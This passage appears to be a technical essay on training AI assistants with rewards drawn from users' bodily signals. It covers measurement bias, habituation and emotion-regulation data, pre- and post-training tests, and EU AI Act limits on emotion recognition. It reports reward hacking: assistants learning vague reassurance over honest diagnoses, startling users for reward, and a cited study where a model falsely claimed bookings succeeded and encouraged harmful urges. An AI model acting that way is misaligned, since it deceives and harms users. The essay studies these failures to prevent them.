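Bodily labels are probably wrong more often for some kinds of reply than for others. Suppose a sensor mislabels 20% of most comparisons but 60% of those in which the better answer contains alarming news. If one comparison in eight involves such news, the average error rate is 25%, which looks safe. But when 80% of people prefer the alarming answer, only 44% of the labels would favor it, so the reward model would learn that people prefer not to hear bad news.

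*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes a similar problem with deliberate ratings. A rater's state can bias their judgements in a consistent direction on certain prompts, and raters who work under the same conditions may share the bias. Reward models are likely to learn this bias as if it were a preference, and collecting more data does not reliably prevent this. A sensor records the person's state directly, which makes it even harder for the developer to tell whether a poor reading comes from the person's mood or the quality of the answer.

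Optimisation then magnifies whatever goes with a high reward. Under the standard method, the best policy gives each reply a probability proportional to

starting probability × e^(βr),

where r is the reward and β is the strength of optimisation. Take an assistant that opens 20% of its replies with "Don't worry", and a bodily reward that is 0.3 higher for those replies and otherwise constant:

| Strength of optimisation (β) | Replies that open with "Don't worry" |
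|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 25% |
| 5 | 53% |
| 10 | 83% |

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that, under weak optimisation, the change in any behaviour is approximately β times the covariance between that behaviour and the reward in the starting model's replies. This change is small if the starting model almost never or almost always behaves that way. Under strong optimisation, a few replies with extremely high rewards can outweigh the average and reverse the direction of the change.

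Researchers studying sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false belief, had a model write 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the user for each prompt containing such a belief. They then scored the replies with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring reply from a growing number of candidates, sycophancy increased on those prompts and decreased on the others. A developer could run the same check on a bodily reward before training by scoring soothing and plain versions of the same advice.

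Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest penalty that stops a behaviour from increasing. In the "Don't worry" example, this penalty is 0.3, subtracted from the reward for each reply that uses the phrase. Applying it requires software that recognises the behaviour reliably, and they concede that an agent may learn to exploit the software's errors. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) adds that correcting one bias can redirect the optimisation to other features that correlate with the reward. An assistant that no longer gains from "Don't worry" might turn to flattery or write shorter sentences.

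### When people do not react

A sensor that registers nothing presents a different problem, which companies already have with clicks. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, study reward models that learn from actions such as copying a reply. Someone who copies an answer presumably liked it, but someone who doesn't may have liked it too, so the logs contain no clear negatives. They also suffer from selection bias, because people copy some kinds of reply much more often than others, whatever they think of them. The model of a copy is

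Y = Y* × T,

where Y is 1 if the user copied the reply, Y* is 1 if they liked it, and T is 1 if they were inclined to act.

Suppose users like 80% of factual answers and copy half of the ones they like, and like 90% of conversational replies but copy only 5% of the ones they like. The logged copying rates would be 40% and 4.5%. An agent trained with a reward model that treated every uncopied reply as a failure would learn to avoid conversation, even though users liked about 90% of the uncopied conversational replies.

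Wang and colleagues estimate liking and the inclination to act at the same time, and divide the uncopied replies among the possible explanations. With this method, the reward model explained 79% of the variance in true preferences on a safety dataset, up from 55%, and 31% on a dataset of helpfulness ratings, up from 12%. They created the implicit feedback by hiding labels in datasets of explicit ratings, so the method may work less well with real users. Their proof that the method is unbiased also assumes that both estimates are correct. This is a strong assumption, because a copying rate of 40% fits 80% liking and 50% inclination as well as it fits 50% liking and 80% inclination.

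Skin conductance has both problems, because a flat trace is ambiguous and some people respond much less than others. The correction for copying doesn't work here, because it relies on every copy being a sign of liking, and a sweat response may not be one.

### An honest diagnosis and a vague reassurance

All of this concerns errors in measuring what the developer wants. The developer may also have chosen the wrong thing to measure, which a better sensor wouldn't fix.

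For example, a medical assistant might have to respond to a worrying test result. An honest diagnosis has a task value of 0.9 and a patient calm score of 0.2, while a vague reassurance scores 0.4 and 0.8 respectively. The reward is the weighted sum from the driving experiment, λ × value + (1 − λ) × calm. The third row adds an honest diagnosis that also explains the next steps kindly.

| Reply | Value | Calm | Reward at λ = 0.25 | Reward at λ = 0.5 | Reward at λ = 0.75 |
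|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest diagnosis | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Vague reassurance | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Honest and kind | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.79 |

Between the first two replies, the assistant prefers vagueness whenever

λ < 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.5), or about 0.55.

The 0.6 is the difference in calm and the 0.5 is the difference in value. At λ = 0.25, one of the best weights for the simulated car, the vague reply earns much more reward. The threshold also depends on the units, because if the developer rescales the calm scores so that the gap between the replies doubles, λ has to exceed 0.71 for the honest reply to earn more. A weight that favors the honest reply with one sensor or reward model may therefore favor the vague reply with another.

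A calm score could be useful for favoring the kind reply, which beats the vague one once λ exceeds about 0.41 and beats the blunt diagnosis at every λ below 1. A safer design would use calm only to choose among replies whose task value is above a floor, say 0.85. This would exclude the vague reply, however soothing it was. But the floor works only if someone supplies an accurate task value.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls a substitute reward hackable if it correlates with the true reward in the starting policy's behaviour, yet optimising it leaves the true reward lower than at the start. Most of an assistant's work might be recipes and directions, where good answers also keep people calm, so a good overall correlation could hide a failure on bad test results. If the assistant initially gave the blunt diagnosis half the time and the vague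 reply otherwise, its average value on bad test results would be 0.65. Training on those two replies at λ = 0.5 would lower it to 0.4.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) proposes training against a set of plausible rewards instead of one. A developer might score each reply by the lowest of its heart, sweat, facial and rating scores. This should help against a quirk of one sensor, but it wouldn't help the patient, because a vague reassurance may score well on all four measures.

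### Acting on the wearer

An agent can also change the signal without changing what it is supposed to reflect. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) calls one version of this a causal failure, in which the measure and the goal share a cause, but changing the measure does not change that cause. The taxi that plays soft music while driving badly is an example, and a monotonous voice that bores the passenger would work nearly as well.

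An agent can also learn to startle people if its reward counts only reductions in arousal. Suppose arousal stands at 2, a sudden noise raises it to 8, and reassurance brings it back to 2. The agent gets 6 points each time it repeats this cycle. Counting increases as losses fixes the problem, because −6 + 6 = 0, and with a discount factor below 1 the agent slightly loses by starting the cycle. The agent can still get a large reward if the baseline is taken just after an alarming message, because the rise in arousal came before the first measurement and isn't counted.

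Bodies also habituate, meaning they respond less to a repeated stimulus. In the master's thesis *Algorithmic Induction of Physiological States*, Berkers (2019) asked whether a reinforcement learner could account for habituation while raising skin conductance. Twenty-one people in virtual reality encountered spiders, snakes and a claustrophobic scene ten times each. Berkers then simulated one participant, whose response to snakes began at 9.0 and fell by about 3% with each repetition, while the response to spiders began at 7.1 and fell by 22%.

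The best plan for 50 presentations was 36 of snakes, 10 of the claustrophobic scene and 4 of spiders. A simple trial-and-error algorithm learned almost exactly that mixture. Berkers then made the simulated response recover fully after six steps without the stimulus. With this change, an algorithm that remembered recent presentations did better than one that didn't after about 25 practice sessions, because it could learn to wait until the response to a stimulus had recovered before presenting it again.

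This agent was never tested on a living person. The participant's responses to the three fears did not differ significantly, so the simulator may have been more predictable than the person it was based on. The thesis also explicitly did not consider how people felt. But the algorithms were standard, and later work with the virtual-spider agent showed that skin conductance can be controlled live.

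Habituation also causes problems for harm labels. With a 22% drop each time, the response to the tenth repetition of something unpleasant is about a tenth of its original size, whether or not the person minds it any less. An assistant penalized for each sweat response would learn that repeating one insult brings a smaller penalty than using new ones.

The best evidence that language models will exploit people's reactions comes from training on deliberate feedback. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small, safety-trained model on thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, the booking tool failed when the model tried to book a ticket. Users who were told about the error tended to give bad ratings, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to suggest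 that the trip was a poor idea.

In another task, simulated users told a therapy chatbot about harmful urges. Even when only 2% of users would reward the chatbot for encouraging those urges, it learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Mixing safety examples into the training reduced the behaviour only a little. Using a second model to filter out bad conversations helped more, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect the behaviour.

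The researchers wrote the simulated users to be exploitable and call one of their four settings unrealistic, so the experiments don't show how often this would happen in a real product. They do show that it can happen when only a small group of users is susceptible, as long as the model has some way to identify them. A live sensor would be a very efficient way to do that. If a developer trains on bodily signals at all, it makes sense to keep individual readings out of the agent's input, so that the agent can't use a particular user's pulse to decide what to say.

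### Wearers who shift their own readings

People regulate their emotions all the time, and someone who knows a company is scoring their pulse has an extra reason to. *Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions* pooled 68 studies in which researchers told healthy adults to reduce a negative emotion. Some participants reinterpreted what they saw, for example by taking a more detached view, while others suppressed their feelings or expressions. The table gives the average difference, in standard deviations, from people who did not regulate their emotions. An asterisk marks a statistically significant effect.

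| Measure | Reinterpreting | Suppressing |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | −0.09* | −0.09 |
| Skin conductance level | −0.07 | 0.11 |
| Height of the finger pulse | −0.02 | −0.11 |
| Finger temperature | 0.16 | −0.33* |
| Frowning muscle | −0.32* | Not pooled |

The largest effect, −0.62, was on the blink that follows a sudden noise, in five samples of people who chose their own method. The muscle measures were also more consistent, although few studies used them.

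On average, people who try to calm down barely change the heart and sweat signals that wristbands record, which is partly good news for a developer. But suppression lowered heart rate by 0.71 in one study and raised it by 0.73 in another, so a developer can't assume that emotion regulation won't affect the signals in a particular product. The people in these studies also weren't trying to fool a sensor. A customer who expects a refund for distress has a reason to, and anyone can change the signals by slowing their breathing, clenching a fist or walking upstairs.

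If reinterpreting a bad situation does make people feel better, the small effects also mean that heart rate and skin conductance barely detect the improvement. An assistant that helped users see a setback differently would get almost no reward based on either measure.

### Smaller jobs for a sensor

The developer could use the sensor's readings to choose which replies to ask people about, as in the case of users who deny their distress. The answers would then over-represent moments of high arousal, but the developer can correct for this by weighting the answers, because the developer sets the probability of asking about each reply.

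Suppose a sensor flags 100 of 1,000 replies. The developer asks people about half of the flagged replies and 5% of the others, and learns that 20 of the 50 flagged ones and 3 of the 45 unflagged ones were upsetting. Without weighting, the estimate is that 24% of replies upset people. Weighting each answer by one over the chance that the developer asked about that reply gives 20 × 2 + 3 × 20 = 100 upsetting replies, or 10%. Each answer about an unflagged reply counts for 20 replies, so the estimate is imprecise until the developer has asked about more of them, but people will tire of the questions.

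Flagging whole episodes for review requires nothing from the user. A reviewer can read the conversation and notice that a user's heart raced because the assistant had uncovered a fraud. If training uses the reviewer's verdict rather than the flag, the agent gains little by soothing people, except that soothed users' conversations are reviewed less often. Reviewing some conversations at random reduces that advantage, and is also the only way this design would catch a harm that causes no arousal.

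A developer can also use a reading as one feature alongside a person's reports, calibrated for that person. The developer fits the reading's weight on days when the person gave both, and the weight falls towards zero if the person's pulse doesn't help predict their opinions. Mouse and eye movements already improve predictions of people's preferences in this way. But the calibration is specific to the assistant the person was using at the time, so the developer has to check it again after each round of training.

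The remaining option is a penalty that the developer freezes before the agent's training begins. McDuff and Kapoor did this when they trained their pulse predictor first and then let the car learn from it. No one's body is involved in the agent's training, so the agent can't influence one. It can still find situations that the predictor misjudges, or do nothing, like the car that barely moved when λ was low. Penalizing only predicted arousal above a limit gives the agent less reason to target the penalty, because below the limit it gains nothing by making people calmer. The limit has to be high enough that the agent isn't penalized for giving an honest diagnosis.

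### A test before and after training

A developer could settle much of this with a two-part experiment. Both parts need a better standard than people's first reactions, such as their judgement a week later, once they have learned whether the advice was right.

The first part again compares models with and without the bodily signal, but this time they predict the considered judgements of people who contributed nothing to the training data. A third model should receive signals shuffled between people. If it does as well as the model with each person's own signals, the improvement came from something other than people's bodily responses.

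A learned reward's accuracy on the data from reward learning doesn't reliably show how accurate it will be during policy training. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) compared a reward learned from labels with errors to one learned from correct labels. The reward learned from labels with errors appeared closer to the true reward on the data from reward learning, but the other was closer in the situations that arose during policy training.

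So in the second part, the developer trains two assistants, one with the bodily signal and one without, and moves both equally far from the same starting point. New people use both without knowing which is which and give considered judgements. The developer repeats this at several strengths of optimisation, because a signal may help at first and do harm later. If the bodily score keeps rising while the judgements get worse, the assistant has learned to produce the signal without the benefit.

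It takes about 780 independent comparisons to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a 55% to 45% preference. If 2% of users are easy to manipulate, only about 16 of those comparisons would come from them, and the average could look excellent even if the assistant harmed all of these users. To detect this harm, the developer would have to recruit such people deliberately and examine their conversations separately, which raises ethical problems.

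### Paid annotators and the EU AI Act

European Union law may prevent a company from collecting the data for such a system from its own staff. The AI Act bans using AI to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025 (Marassi, 2025, *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*). One scientific reason for it, given in Recital 44 of the Act, is that emotional expression varies considerably between cultures and situations, and even within one person (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025, *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace*).

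The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers emotions or intentions from biometric data. According to Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses*, regulators don't count detecting a smile as emotion recognition, but they do count concluding that the person is happy. By that logic, recording an annotator's pulse is probably allowed under this rule, while labelling the recording "distressed" is not. A network that predicts only the height of a pulse wave, as McDuff and Kapoor's did, falls between these cases because its output isn't an emotion label but the developer uses it as if it were.

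It seems fairly clear that the ban covers employed annotators. According to Marassi, the European Commission's guidelines apply it to employers who use such systems in physical or virtual workplaces, from recruitment to dismissal. The ban would therefore still apply to annotators who work from home, and their consent would not change that, because the only exceptions are for medical and safety reasons. Freelancers who label data through an online platform are a harder case, because the ban doesn't mention them and the guidelines are not binding.

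Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025) explains that the Commission reads the exceptions to the ban narrowly, and that a system to detect burnout or depression at work would still be illegal. A company may therefore be unable to justify monitoring annotators for their own good, for example when they review disturbing material. FPF's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* notes that the ban does not cover every emotion recognition system, so a company may still be able to collect wristband readings from customers who use an assistant at home. The ban could apply if an employer gave its staff the same assistant and wristband.
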